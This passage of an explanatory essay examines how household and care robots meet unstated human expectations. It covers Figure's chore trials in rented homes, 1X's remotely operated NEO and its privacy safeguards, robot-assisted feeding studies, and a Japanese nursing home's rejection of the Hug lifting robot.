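| Making a bed | Two pillows and both corners of the duvet are at the top of the bed, and the duvet is flat | 1 minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
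| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Before each trial, people threw the toys around the room, dropped the towels haphazardly and messed up the bedding. A robot got no credit for completing part of a chore, so it failed if it folded a towel neatly but missed the basket. If someone had to step in for safety, the trial ended as a failure.

Figure calls the result "zero-shot", meaning done without training on examples. That applies to the homes and the objects but not to the chores. The company collected no data in the 30 homes. It obtained the toys, towels and bedding separately, then had an AI model and human reviewers check that none of them appeared in the recordings used to teach the chores. But the robots had already learned elsewhere to pick up toys, fold towels and make beds. Figure also trained a separate version of the network for each chore, so no robot had to work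 out what needed doing.

Both columns of results are for robots that learned the chores from the same recordings, but the more successful robots had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people working. Figure's text gives the success rate without this pretraining as 9 per cent, but the counts in its chart give 8. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report, none of the three chores made up more than 1.9 per cent of Index, so the robots had probably gained something more general than extra practice at folding towels. Chance could have moved the 56 per cent by about five points either way, or by more if some homes were much easier than others, but it can't explain the gap between the two columns.

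### What 56 per cent would mean at home

Someone who asks for all three chores before dinner would rarely get them. If each succeeds 56 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all three succeed is

0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 0.18

Multiplying the separate success rates for the three chores gives nearly the same result, 17 per cent. The chores may not be independent, because a roomy, well-lit house probably makes all of them easier. If so, the chance of succeeding at all three would be higher, but no higher than the 40 per cent rate for toys alone.

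The robot's chance of finishing all three chores would rise to about 52 per cent if the household gave it a second attempt at any chore it failed, provided that attempt was as likely to succeed as the first. It might well be less likely to succeed, because whatever caused the first failure would often still be there.

Counting the toy task as a success only when all 14 toys are collected also makes the robot look worse than a family might find it. If the robot has the same chance of putting away each toy, a 40 per cent success rate means it puts away each one about 94 per cent of the time, since 0.937¹⁴ ≈ 0.40. Most parents would be happy with a room where one toy was left out.

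Figure's earlier model, Helix 02, needed recordings from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate in unfamiliar homes with half as much training data for the chore. Figure acknowledges that general-purpose humanoids remain an unsolved problem.

### What the criteria leave out

Most parents want toys in a basket at the end of the day, so the first criterion reflects a real expectation. But staff had scattered these toys for the test, and in a family home toys usually lie where somebody was playing. A parent would step around a half-built train track and leave out the bear that a child wants at bedtime. A robot that did the same would fail Figure's criterion.

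The robot also had only toys to collect, so it didn't have to decide whether an open letter on the sofa was mess. Park's criterion, as stated, has no penalty for putting the letter in the basket too. Figure's article about the previous model, *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, lists scattered objects, narrow paths between furniture and soft materials among the difficulties of this chore. These are difficulties of perception and movement, and a family would add the difficulty of knowing what to leave alone.

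Figure graded the folded towels by the distance between their corners, which anyone can measure with a ruler. Households also like neat corners, but some fold towels in thirds to fit a narrow shelf. People folding laundry also notice whether it is dry, because a damp towel left in a basket will smell within days, however well it is folded. This fact goes unstated, though it takes only one sentence to explain. The trial couldn't test whether a robot would check for dampness, because Figure had supplied the towels, presumably dry.

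The third criterion replaced a shared judgement about what a made bed looks like with a requirement that the pillows and the corners of the duvet reach the top third of the bed. Some people prefer to leave the duvet thrown back to air the bed, and couples may mind whose pillow is on which side. A helper would also check that the bed was empty, since someone who works nights may be asleep in it at noon.

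智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), another Chinese report, describes a robot that straightened the pillows, spread the duvet and tucked in a corner that was hanging over the edge. The reporter thought this was a little more careful than a person would have been. The criterion didn't require the robot to tuck in the corner. It may have learned to do this from people in its training videos, and an owner who prefers a loose duvet would need a way to tell it to stop.

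In another video, a person hands the robot a basket, and the robot collects scattered objects in it. When it misses one, it tries again from a different angle. It then puts the basket in a corner of the room. Taking the basket was the closest these robots came to reaching agreement with a person in the moment, but neither the person nor the robot had to adjust to what the other wanted.

In Figure's evaluation, only the safety rule let a person's judgement of the robot's behaviour affect its score. BEHAVIOR has no such rule, so a robot there can drop a mixer without losing points. But Figure's staff intervened to prevent harm, so they had little reason to stop a robot for walking into a bedroom without knocking, and no resident was there to object.

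### Prompts that describe how to do a chore

Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the program from the first section, also benefited from varied training data. In the drawer test with unfamiliar objects, the company found that the robot went for the right object 94 per cent of the time with the full program, but only 33 per cent of the time when the training left out recordings from stationary robots in many other homes. These percentages aren't comparable with Figure's, because going for the right object is only the start of a chore.

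π0.5 learned partly from web pictures and text, and Figure's earlier Helix 02 started from a model that already connected images with language. Figure trained Helix 2.5 from scratch on Index alone. The videos in Index have captions, but Helix 2.5 still had much less chance than π0.5 to learn from text what people expect in a home.

Physical Intelligence has since built π0.7, whose prompts describe how to do a task as well as what to do. A prompt can include a detailed description in words, generated pictures of what the scene should look like at a later stage, and data about the recording. The company reports that the program follows varied instructions in unfamiliar places, including chores with several stages and different kitchen appliances.

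Suppose two people are recorded clearing a table, one carefully and one in a rush. If both recordings are labeled only "clear the table", a network trained to imitate them has nothing to indicate which manner to use. If the labels also describe how each person worked, the network can learn both manners, and an owner can later request the careful one.

This could help with household norms, because many of them, such as not hurrying the grandfather, concern how a task is done rather than where the plates end up. A picture of the finished table could also show the mother's mug still beside her chair, so nobody would have to describe it. But somebody has to know that the grandfather needs time before they can put that in a prompt, and pictures of the table at each stage would not show whether he felt rushed.

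### What NEO does alone and when a person takes over

1X charges $20,000 for a NEO, or $499 a month, and takes a refundable $200 deposit with each order. The robot is 168 cm tall and has a soft body. 1X kept its weight to 30 kg, about half that of competing robots, to make it safer around children and pets.

*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), 1X's launch announcement, lists what the robot will do by itself from the first day: open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. Under the announced plan, owners can also schedule chores for it to do while they are out. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a "1X Expert", an employee who guides it through the work.

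Even the basic functions need some knowledge of the household. A robot can learn to turn a door handle in a factory, but to open the door for guests, it must know who counts as a guest. A family may welcome an aunt at any hour but want a former lodger kept out.

In public tests of NEO so far, a remote employee has done much of the work. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, recounts a day that the journalist Joanna Stern spent with the robot for the Wall Street Journal. An employee wearing a virtual-reality headset steered NEO the whole time as it put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded Stern's sweater and fetched water from the fridge. When the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork tried NEO, it failed to pick something up from the floor and had trouble balancing, and a person again had to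 finish the chores. Stern's test dates from around the launch in 2025, so the robot may well do more by itself now.

The operator, whom 1X employs, brings judgement that no robot in the earlier sections had. Households that bought a bread machine had to supply that judgement themselves. Anyone who has lived with other people knows that a half-full wine glass may still be in use, and would probably hesitate at a closed bedroom door even without a rule about doors. If the owner is in the room and can talk with the operator, they can also settle questions as they arise, much as the participants in the packing study did with the expert who steered the arm.

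A remote operator doesn't know the unstated facts of a particular house. They may know that many people keep wooden salad bowls out of the dishwasher, but they can't know which mug stays by which chair. An operator who grew up elsewhere may also have a different idea of a tidy kitchen. If a different operator connects each time, the owner will have to explain the mug again unless the company keeps notes.

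Somebody in the house also has to notice that a chore needs doing, decide whether NEO can manage it alone and book the session. In Daminger's terms, the operator takes over the work, but the household still does most of the anticipating and some of the monitoring. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, argues that any assessment of the robot's autonomy and cost should include the operator's involvement. Such an assessment should also include the owner's time.

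### New expectations about being watched

An operator who can see through the robot's cameras that the grandfather is still eating can also see the rest of the room. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, has said that buyers of the first robots must accept that an employee will see them and their homes. Компьютерра lists the protections 1X offers. An operator connects only with the owner's permission and at an agreed time. The owner can have people blurred in the picture and can declare rooms off limits. A ring on the robot's head lights up while someone is connected.

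Asking permission respects the old expectation that strangers don't come in unannounced. But one person may give permission for the whole household. If a mother books a session for four o'clock, her teenage son may not know about it when he comes home from school. The glowing ring on the robot's head is meant to alert him, and it will if he can see it and knows what it means, but a visiting friend probably won't know.

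A list of forbidden rooms is a good use of a plain rule. The language models in Zhao and colleagues' simulated scenes hardly ever respected private rooms, whereas a robot with a map that locks those rooms can stay out without using judgement. The rule covers less than people expect, though, because people also need privacy in the rest of the house. Someone may take a call from the doctor in the hall, or change a wet shirt beside the washing machine.

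Blurring people protects them, but it also hides what the operator needs to see to behave well. A slow eater's face and hands show whether he has finished, and the more the blur hides them, the more the operator has to guess. The blur may also leave an opened letter or a pill box legible. The family could put such things away before each session, but that adds another chore.

The norm against reading someone's letter is also harder to enforce when the operator is remote. A cleaner who picks up the letter knows that somebody might walk in. The family can see where the robot's head is pointing, but not what the operator is reading on the screen, so they wouldn't know whom to blame. They have to trust the company to supervise its staff.

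Some of these worries remain when no operator is connected. Jang and colleagues say that NEO recognises when someone is speaking to it, and listens and responds only when appropriate. Its microphones must therefore pick up at least some speech that isn't meant for it. The robot also remembers earlier conversations and adapts to them. A couple might want it to remember their shopping list but forget an argument they had in the same kitchen on the same evening. The announcement doesn't explain how NEO decides what is appropriate.

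People have had very little time to develop norms for sessions in which a remote operator controls a robot in the home. Hosts may eventually be expected to warn guests before a session, as some now mention a doorbell camera, or it may become rude to hold one while guests are there. 1X had to design its controls before anyone could know which norms would develop. Scheduling may be its best protection, because an owner can have everyone leave the house while the operator works, but then nobody is there to explain household preferences, such as that the mug belongs by the chair.

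### Who has a robot at home

It is still unclear how many customers have had to make these decisions. 1X says that people ordered 10,000 NEOs, its entire production capacity for the first year, within five days of the launch. In April 2026, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) told customers who kept asking where their robots were that some would get one that year and others later. For the time being, the company was giving priority to its own employees, who would test the robots in their homes.

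On 2 October Salvador described the deliveries as the company's plans and warned against treating them as evidence that many households had a robot. Three weeks later, a Компьютерра headline announced that humanoids had finally arrived in people's flats, but the article's examples of NEO at work came from journalists' tests. Neither report establishes that a paying customer had received a NEO by then. Owners' opinions of living with one would be more useful than either report.

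For now, the evidence comes mainly from homes that Figure rented, short tests by journalists, and what 1X's employees report to the company. Those employees are useful testers because they live with the robot, but they may be more patient with it than a customer who has paid $20,000.

### What the companies learn from homes

Figure gets most of its data about homes from people who film themselves. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, anyone can download an app, record chores at home or at work, and earn money for the videos. When the company made the project public, it had paid these contributors, whom it calls Creators, $15 million, and more than 44,000 of them were active each week. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, puts the number of contributors at over 90,000 by October and reports that together they add about 35 minutes of recorded activity every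 second.

Each thousand hours of video covers 373 tasks and 116 environments, so Figure gets less than nine hours of video from each environment on average. That is enough to learn how people make beds there, but far too little to learn what the family does on the two evenings a year when a friend with a nut allergy comes to dinner.

Figure also removes video segments that closely resemble ones it already has, and rebalances the rest. This makes sense for teaching skills, because the thousandth recording of the same person folding the same towel adds little. But repetition is the main evidence of a family's habits. If the filter discards most recordings of evenings when someone leaves the same chair empty, leaving it empty will look accidental in the few that remain.

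The people in the videos also have permissions that a robot lacks. Someone filming at home can open any drawer and walk into most rooms without knocking. According to Figure's *Project Go-Big*, an earlier version of Helix learned to move around from human video alone. A robot that learns this way could pick up a resident's freedom of movement, though families might expect it to behave more like a guest. Garfinkel's students annoyed their parents by behaving like lodgers, whereas a robot could cause offence by behaving too much like a member of the family.

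1X learns from its customers' homes more directly. Each session with an operator completes a chore and gives the robot an example to learn from. Børnich argues that the company can't improve the product without customers' data. According to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, early buyers will in effect help train later robots. Recordings of these sessions should suit NEO well because they show its own body doing chores among a real family's belongings. They will also contain the operators' habits, including any that the owner disliked but didn't mention out of politeness.

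Neither company has described a way to train its robots on residents' complaints. Figure gives its contributors immediate feedback, but this tells them how to make better videos. Jang and colleagues say NEO adapts to past conversations, which might let it remember an owner's remark about a mug. They don't say whether such remarks reach the model that controls NEO's movements.

A robot needs more than a recording to learn from a correction. Suppose an operator puts the mother's mug in the dishwasher, she objects, and the operator takes it out and returns it to her chair. A network that only imitates the recording may learn to put mugs in the dishwasher and take them out again. To learn what she meant, it needs a label that marks the first movement as a mistake, and ideally her reason. The comparison between the mug's two positions could also train a reward function, as in the tidying studies.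 Prompts like those of π0.7 could also help, since the data about each recording could in principle include whether anyone objected to it.

A company would still have to decide whose complaints to use. The mother's objection should change what NEO does with her mug, but it shouldn't teach every NEO in the country to leave mugs beside chairs. If the company pooled complaints from all its customers, it would again be measuring average taste. Applying each household's complaints only in that household would preserve the local rule, but it would also create a detailed record of what that family minds.

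Both companies' robots mainly had to show bodily skill. Figure's completed whole chores in unfamiliar homes a little more than half the time, and in the tests journalists described, a person controlled the hands of 1X's NEO. Figure avoided most unstated facts by supplying the objects itself, while NEO's owners have to explain such facts to an operator or to the robot. Shared judgement came from 1X's operators and from the people who wrote Figure's criteria, so neither company's tests show that a robot had acquired it. While connected to NEO, an operator can reach agreement in the moment with someone at home, but the robot's part is to reproduce the operator's movements. Neither company has yet shown whether a robot can learn from this to make such agreements by itself.

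## Robots that feed people who cannot feed themselves

A robot that feeds someone has to establish before nearly every mouthful that the person is ready for the fork. Tyler Schrenk, who had quadriplegia and helped design a feeding robot at the University of Washington, let only his mother feed him for a long time. He told the researchers that eating is "so individualized, with so many intricacies", and he hoped that with a robot "it would be me feeding me".

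### From the plate to the mouth

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes the robot Schrenk worked on, an arm that holds a fork and fits on a wheelchair or a hospital table. Somebody else cuts up the food and sets up the arm. The person eating then controls the arm from a web page on a phone or tablet, and each mouthful takes six steps.

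| Step | What the robot does | What people expect without saying so |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the bite | Shows the plate on the screen, where the user taps a piece | The person eating decides what comes next, and may save the best piece for last |
| Pick it up | Skewers the piece with one of seven movements | The piece fits the mouth and has the right amount of sauce on it |
| Bring it near | Moves to a resting position, then to one where its camera can see the face | Nothing drips, and the arm doesn't come between two people who are talking |
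| Wait | Holds still until the user gives a signal | Nobody offers food to someone who is chewing or in the middle of a sentence |
| Transfer | Moves the fork in a straight line to the mouth | The fork stays well away from the eyes and stops within easy reach |
| Withdraw | Moves back when the user has finished | The next forkful doesn't follow at once |

Engineers have several ways to give robots the bodily skill of picking up and carrying food. In *Demonstration-Based Robotic Feeding Using Dynamic Movement Primitives* (2026), a robot learned to scoop and feed from recorded demonstrations, then adjusted its movements to the positions of the tray and the mouth. *A Pivot-Based Kirigami Utensil for Hand-Held and Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2026) presents a spoon that a small motor opens and closes to prevent spills. Like the ribs in the bread machine, the spoon replaces part of a skill with a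 mechanism. Only students without disabilities had tried it.

Some people can't lean forward, so the robot must put the food inside their mouths. According to *Using machine learning robotic feeding system empowers users with mobility issues* (Advanced Science News), some users can't open their mouths a full inch, and a muscle spasm can happen while the fork is inside. A team at Cornell University therefore had its robot track the mouth continuously instead of looking once and assuming the person would keep still.

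### Meals outside the laboratory

Researchers had mostly tested feeding robots in laboratories, where they could control almost everything about the meal. The University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) describes two studies without this control. In the first, six people with motor impairments ate food of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room, with a researcher for company.

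The robot was slow. A typical mouthful took one to nearly two and a half minutes, depending on the person, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. It picked up the food in 65 to 88 per cent of attempts. Once it had the food, it stopped where the person could eat it every time for five of the six users, and 94 per cent of the time for the sixth. Users dealt with 47 problems themselves, 22 of them at one meal where pop-ups kept appearing on the phone. Researchers stepped in 24 times. Even so, users generally rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence.

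In the second study, one of the six, Jonathan Ko, used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. He began each meal by adjusting the arm's positions, because he spent some days in bed and others in his wheelchair. When reflections from his forehead interfered with face detection, a caregiver put a cap on him. When face detection still failed, he steered the arm himself, and he found a resting position from which a single button press would bring the fork to his mouth. Mol and colleagues call this kind of trial and adjustment tinkering, though here the person receiving the care was doing it.

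Ko used the robot to eat while watching television, while having dinner with a caregiver and while a caregiver did the laundry. He couldn't eat while working, because he had to keep an eye on the robot. But he imagined leaving a plate beside him all day and taking a bite every half hour "guilt-free", since nobody would be waiting. A person being fed feels pressure about taking up a helper's time, even if the helper never mentions it. The robot relieves some of that pressure during the meal, but some of it shifts to the preparations. Ko thought his caregivers would reasonably offer to feed him instead if setting up took too long.

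Feeding robots have had few long trials at home. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reported that Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, had fed himself at home with a mobile robot. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that many people get daily help from wheelchair-mounted robot arms, but that relatively few other systems have been used repeatedly at home. In its own long-term home trial, users controlled the robot through muscle signals to do a broad range of daily tasks.

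### Changing the robot by talking to it

Ko changed his robot's behaviour through a settings menu. Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) built a robot at Cornell, called FEAST, that also accepts requests in ordinary words. They first interviewed 21 people who need help with eating and collected 46 kinds of request. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as it could, while another had a breathing tube in the throat and had to eat slowly. By the researchers' own count, FEAST can meet 36 of the 46 kinds, compared with 17 for the Washington robot.

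Suppose someone asks the robot to move out of the way after every bite. A language model receives the request and a description of the robot's program, which consists of small steps with labelled settings. It turns the request into a change to the program, in this case an extra step that draws the arm back. A separate check then allows the change only if every setting stays within a range the researchers chose and any added step is one of three kinds: pausing, waiting for a gesture or drawing back. If the change passes, the robot adopts it, and a language model writes a short summary for the user.

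Users can also invent gestures. They name and describe the gesture, then record three to five examples of making it and the same number of not making it. The language model writes a small program to tell the two apart, tests the program on the examples and rewrites it if it makes mistakes. Benjamin Howe, who has a spinal cord injury and is one of the paper's authors, used this feature when he ate with company. The robot normally brought food when he opened his mouth, so talking would have set it off. He taught it to wait until he had held his mouth open for five seconds. The program classified 83 per cent of his examples correctly.

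Other safeguards don't depend on language. The person eating has an emergency stop button. The robot ignores faces outside the area where it expects the user's head, so it won't try to feed a caregiver standing behind the chair. If the fork meets too much force, its holder snaps and leaves only the tip in the person's mouth. The Washington robot stops if it meets more than one newton of force, roughly the weight of a small apple, on its way to the face.

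These checks prevent dangerous changes, but a harmless misunderstanding can pass all of them. Aimee Whitneck, another author, has multiple sclerosis and asked to press a button after taking a sip. The language model applied this to bites and face wipes too. Whitneck noticed because the summary mentioned it, then needed four more requests and two questions to get the right combination. The limits can also be wrong for a particular person. At the same meal, the researchers had to reduce the minimum distance between the fork and Whitneck's mouth from seven centimetres to six.

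Whitneck and Howe ate three meals each at home. The robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts and delivered it in 70 of 76. Researchers intervened 18 times and answered 20 questions. Both users felt more in control than with their human caregivers. But they had helped develop the robot for over two years, so newcomers might find it harder to use. An occupational therapist who was new to the robot successfully set up ten imagined situations, though it took three requests to make the robot stop waiting for an open mouth.

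### One dinner in company

Whitneck's last meal with the robot was chicken strips and hash browns, with a researcher sitting to the right as a dinner companion. Before the meal, the researchers had set the height of the table, the area where the robot should look for a head and the range allowed for each setting. The robot also started with the choices Whitneck had made at an earlier dinner alone.

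Whitneck then chose to have the robot alternate between chicken and hash browns and keep quiet for the whole meal. It also had to draw back after every bite, because the companion sat directly across from it and its arm would have been in the way. Howe hadn't needed this, since his companion sat in front of him and he sometimes forgot that the robot was there.

The remaining problem was timing each mouthful. The robot brought the food only when Whitneck's mouth opened very wide, which didn't happen in conversation, and a sensor in the fork detected when the bite was gone. All 12 bites went well, but between bites the robot counted down to the next one unless someone stopped it. Whitneck had set the countdown to 100 seconds, but had to keep watching it while trying to follow the conversation.

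When the countdown ended, the robot would only fetch another piece of food and wait for an open mouth. Still, a fork waiting in the air can make a person feel they should hurry. Whitneck planned to choose a much longer countdown next time, but the paper gives a range of 5 to 100 seconds for a setting of this kind, so that option was apparently unavailable. A wider range would help, but no single countdown can suit every conversation, because a good story may last two minutes or ten. Whitneck had to set the timing once, in advance, while two people at a table normally settle it with a glance during the meal.

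### Predicting when someone is ready

A robot that could read such glances wouldn't need a countdown. Ondras, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Commensality*, tried to teach one by filming 30 groups of three people eating together. Their network used six seconds of behaviour at a time to predict whether a person was about to take a bite, because the robot took about that long to bring food to the mouth.

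The network was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for predicting a bite every time. The most useful information was how many bites the person had taken and how long ago the last one was. Without it, accuracy fell to 78 per cent. Leaving out who was speaking, where people were looking or how they were moving made almost no difference, at least when the researchers removed only one of these at a time.

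The people in the films could all feed themselves, but someone with paralysis moves differently, so the researchers gave the robot a version that ignored the user's movements. It judged whether the user was ready from their eating rhythm and their two companions' behaviour. In tests with ten groups, people preferred this version to opening their mouths for food or getting it at fixed intervals. However, Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) point out in *WAFFLE* that on most measures it wasn't significantly better than opening the mouth, and that nobody with a motor impairment had tried it.

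Padmanabha and colleagues went back to watching the person being fed. Their user wears glasses with a motion sensor, and a microphone against the throat that picks up chewing, swallowing and speech. From these signals, a program continually estimates how many seconds remain until the next bite:

- if the estimate is no more than τ, the robot moves forward
- if the estimate is more than τ, the robot stops

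The user chooses τ on a scale from cautious to assertive. Suppose τ is six seconds and the program estimates five, so the fork starts to approach. If the person then begins to answer a question and the estimate rises to nine, the fork stops where it is and resumes its approach when the estimate drops below six.

Fifteen people without impairments compared this with the two simpler methods. Most preferred it, whether eating alone or in company, and it did at least as well on measures such as the feeling of control. Two people with motor impairments also used it successfully at home. It comes closer to agreement in the moment than anything Figure or 1X has shown, because the robot and the person can both adjust while the fork is moving, without the person having to give a command.

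But the program learned partly from an observer's judgement of when someone was ready. Six of the 14 people in its training data moved the robot themselves with a button. For the other eight, a researcher secretly pressed the button after looking for signs that caregivers use, such as chewing, talking and glancing at the robot. The program may therefore imitate a careful helper well, but it would also repeat the helper's mistakes.

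### Anticipation or command

Ondras and colleagues think a robot should offer food without waiting for a request. They argue that having to trigger every bite is inconvenient when eating with other people and hard for people with cognitive disabilities. The Washington study supports the first point. People who controlled the robot by voice or with a mouth joystick couldn't give it a command while they were chewing or talking. One person Jenamani and colleagues interviewed also wanted the robot to choose the bites during meals with other people.

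Another said that pressing a switch and waiting for something to happen made them feel "like I'm no longer in control". Ko found it "weirdly empowering" to feed himself, even if it took three times as long. People volunteer for these studies, so those who take part may care more than most about doing things for themselves. Few of the participants had trouble making or expressing decisions. The studies therefore don't show how many people in general would prefer each approach.

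The same person may want a robot to anticipate some needs and wait for instructions on others. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six people with disabilities to imagine a robot helping them at a restaurant. No robot took part, so the answers describe what participants hoped for. The researchers conclude that participants wanted a robot to anticipate their needs, but their examples are preparing to pay and planning a route to the door. At the table, participants wanted to be in charge. They wanted the robot to raise a glass for a toast when told to, but never to start the toast itself.

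One participant imagined thinking "hand me my coffee" and having the robot do it. That would still be a command, but without the effort of giving one. Much of the disagreement seems to come from confusing the effort of giving a command with the decision behind it. People who ask for anticipation often want to avoid interrupting a conversation or searching for a button, while people who ask for control want to decide what goes into their mouths. A robot can satisfy both if it prepares the likely next bite and then waits for a small signal. The Washington robot waits by default and lets users turn on automatic steps. FEAST counts down and then proceeds unless the user objects, which suits someone eating alone in front of the television better than someone in the middle of telling a story.

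A care robot should therefore learn some of people's wishes without asking, but not others. Preferences about speed, sauce and where the arm rests stay much the same during a meal, so a robot could reasonably learn them from past meals. Whitneck wanted something like this because making every request afresh for a new setting was tiring. Researchers have also begun to apply preference learning to other kinds of physical help. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) covers how fast a robot helping people with paralysis should move, how often it should announce what it is doing and how close it should come, but deliberately leaves out feeding.

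Readiness for a bite is much harder to learn by watching. The formula that estimates preferences from choices about mugs assumes that people take what they like better, but someone may eat a bite just because the fork is already at their lips. Suppose a person always accepts a bite when ready, and accepts four out of five that come too early. If the robot thought the two cases equally likely, an accepted bite would raise its estimate that the person was ready only to

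0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

Weak evidence of this kind would add up over many observations of a lasting habit, such as where the mugs go. It can't add up in the same way for readiness for the next bite, which may change from one mouthful to the next. A refused bite is much more informative, but by then the robot has already interrupted the person.

Watching someone closely enough to guess can also intrude on their privacy. One of Kashyap and colleagues' participants said that friends can tell when he is tired because his hand shakes, and participants wanted the robot to notice such things too. But they didn't want it to work out their diagnoses, and a microphone on the throat throughout dinner might reveal a lot about someone's health.

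Schrenk and Ko valued making the decision as well as getting the right bite, and even a robot that always guessed correctly would take that choice away from them. But for someone who can't signal clearly, a careful guess may be the best option, preferably with a caregiver nearby who knows that person and can correct the robot.

Feeding involved all four kinds of expectation. The robots had enough bodily skill for most bites of suitable food, though Ko's robot still struggled with ramen. Users could use menus and spoken requests to tell the robots unstated facts, such as how much ranch dressing they liked, but the robots sometimes misunderstood. Shared judgement about manners came mostly from the users, who silenced the robot or moved it aside when they had company. Agreement in the moment worked best when the robots waited for a signal such as an open mouth. Prediction made this less work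 for the person eating, but only two people with motor impairments tested it in WAFFLE's home trials.

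## A lifting robot in a Japanese nursing home

The anthropologist James Wright watched staff at a Japanese nursing home try out a lifting robot called Hug, and described the trial in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). The staff rejected the robot, even though most of them had back pain and lifted residents by hand all day. They did so partly because it made extra work and partly because they thought it was a disrespectful way to treat old people.

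### Hundreds of lifts a day

Wright first spent three months with engineers at the national institute that ran Japan's main care-robot project. He knew of only one visit they made to a care home during that time. He then spent seven months at a publicly funded home in Kanagawa Prefecture, which he calls Sakura. Wright reported in a 2019 article that it had 37 care staff and 80 residents with an average age of 89. Nearly all the residents had some dementia or a serious physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs.

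Staff lifted each resident who needed it eight times a day, according to Marshall's (2023) *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*. Anne Allison's review, *Robots Won't Save Japan*, mentions 400 lifts a day. If that is the total for the home, about 50 residents needed lifting. Each of the 37 staff would do about 11 lifts a day if they all worked every day, and more in practice because some would be off.

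Marshall says that 86 per cent of staff complained of back pain, and Wright gives a similar figure, "over 80%", in a conversation with the anthropologist Jason Danely (Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*). Allison reports that 58 per cent had back problems caused by lifting, which may be a narrower count. By either figure, Hug addressed a problem that most of the staff had. The government also hoped that machines like it would make care work easier to bear and so relieve the shortage of carers.

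### A lift by hand and a lift with Hug

To lift someone by hand, one or two carers raise the person, turn them and lower them onto a bed, wheelchair or toilet. It usually takes less than a minute. Wright noticed that Sakura's carers talked to residents constantly during transfers, and used the time to joke and gossip. A carer holding someone can also feel whether the person is pushing with their legs or going stiff, and can wait a moment or say something reassuring.

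*Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022) describes how Hug does the same job:

1. The carer fetches the machine, which weighed 60 kg in the version the researchers studied, and wheels it forward until it touches the resident's knees.
2. The carer lowers the padded support until it lightly touches the resident's thighs, then slides two soft robotic arms under the resident's armpits. The resident holds on to a pair of handles.
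3. The carer presses "Stand up". The arms rotate while the main shaft sinks, so the resident's chest moves forward instead of straight up. The resident's bottom leaves the seat, with the knees as the pivot, and the machine then rises until the resident is standing.
4. The carer wheels the machine to the new seat, presses "Sit down" and puts the machine away.

The carer can still talk throughout, but also has to attend to knees, pads and buttons. Because the carer no longer bears the resident's weight, they learn much less through touch. Pressing the button starts the same movement whether or not the resident is ready, so the carer has to check by looking and asking. Hornecker, Bischof and colleagues (2020), in *The Interactive Enactment of Care Technologies*, observed other lifting devices in care and found that they worked only because staff guided residents through every transfer. Like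 the helper who holds out a flannel in the bath, the carer has to reach an agreement with the resident before anything moves, without any help from Hug.

### Why the staff gave it up

Wright describes the staff's reaction in *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. They said almost at once that Hug looked scary and that residents wouldn't like it. When the staff tried it, a couple of residents found it uncomfortable and others said it was fine. The staff took the complaints as a reason to stop using it. They wanted to care for residents with their own hands, and one said the robot moved people around "like a piece of luggage".

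Staff also had practical objections to Hug. They couldn't leave it in a corridor or a bedroom, because a resident might trip over it or press a button by mistake. Hundt (2024) points out in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* that they therefore had to move the robot every time before they could transfer a person. The machine was too big for some rooms and hallways, and it caused traffic jams. A blog post by the recruiter Ross Clennett (2024) quotes Wright's list of the chores that Sakura's robots created. Staff had to move, clean and start up the robots, explain them to residents repeatedly, watch them in use and store them afterwards. The engineers who developed the devices sometimes didn't regard this as work.

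After six-week trials, the manager decided that none of the three robots Sakura tested had saved enough labour. When the staff learned what the robots cost, they asked why the money couldn't go towards their pay. They accepted other technology, such as the iPads they used to keep records. Nobody at Sakura thought cleaning floors needed a human touch, so the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners.

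The other two robots also made work, though the staff liked them better at first. Paro is a furry robot seal that wriggles and cries when people stroke it or speak to it. One man kept trying to unzip its skin, and a woman refused to eat or sleep unless it was beside her, so staff had to supervise it and often put it out of reach. Pepper, a humanoid about four feet tall, led exercise classes, but residents at the back could hardly see or hear it, and few followed its instructions until a carer stood next to it and copied its movements. A columnist for the Taipei Times (2026) saw the same arrangement at a Japanese facility, although Pepper's manufacturer has stopped making it.

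### A home where Hug worked

The 2022 study of Hug was much more favourable. Its researchers timed carers in one home that had used the machine daily for over two years and in another that had just received it.

| | New home, second week | New home, fifth week | Practised home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a transfer with Hug | 4.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Share of transfers that used Hug | 18% | 30% | 97% |

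In the home with practised carers, a lift took 2.4 minutes in total, including fetching the machine and putting it away. That is more than twice as long as a lift by hand, but less than half the 5.5 minutes an ordinary sling hoist takes. All eight carers questioned there said Hug had reduced the physical strain. The residents also used their own legs, which helps keep them strong.

The researchers concluded that Hug takes at least six weeks to master. Sakura's trial lasted six weeks, so its staff may have judged the machine just as it would have started to be worth the effort. But the practised home was one of the few that had kept Hug for years. Homes whose staff hated it would have sent it back and couldn't have taken part.

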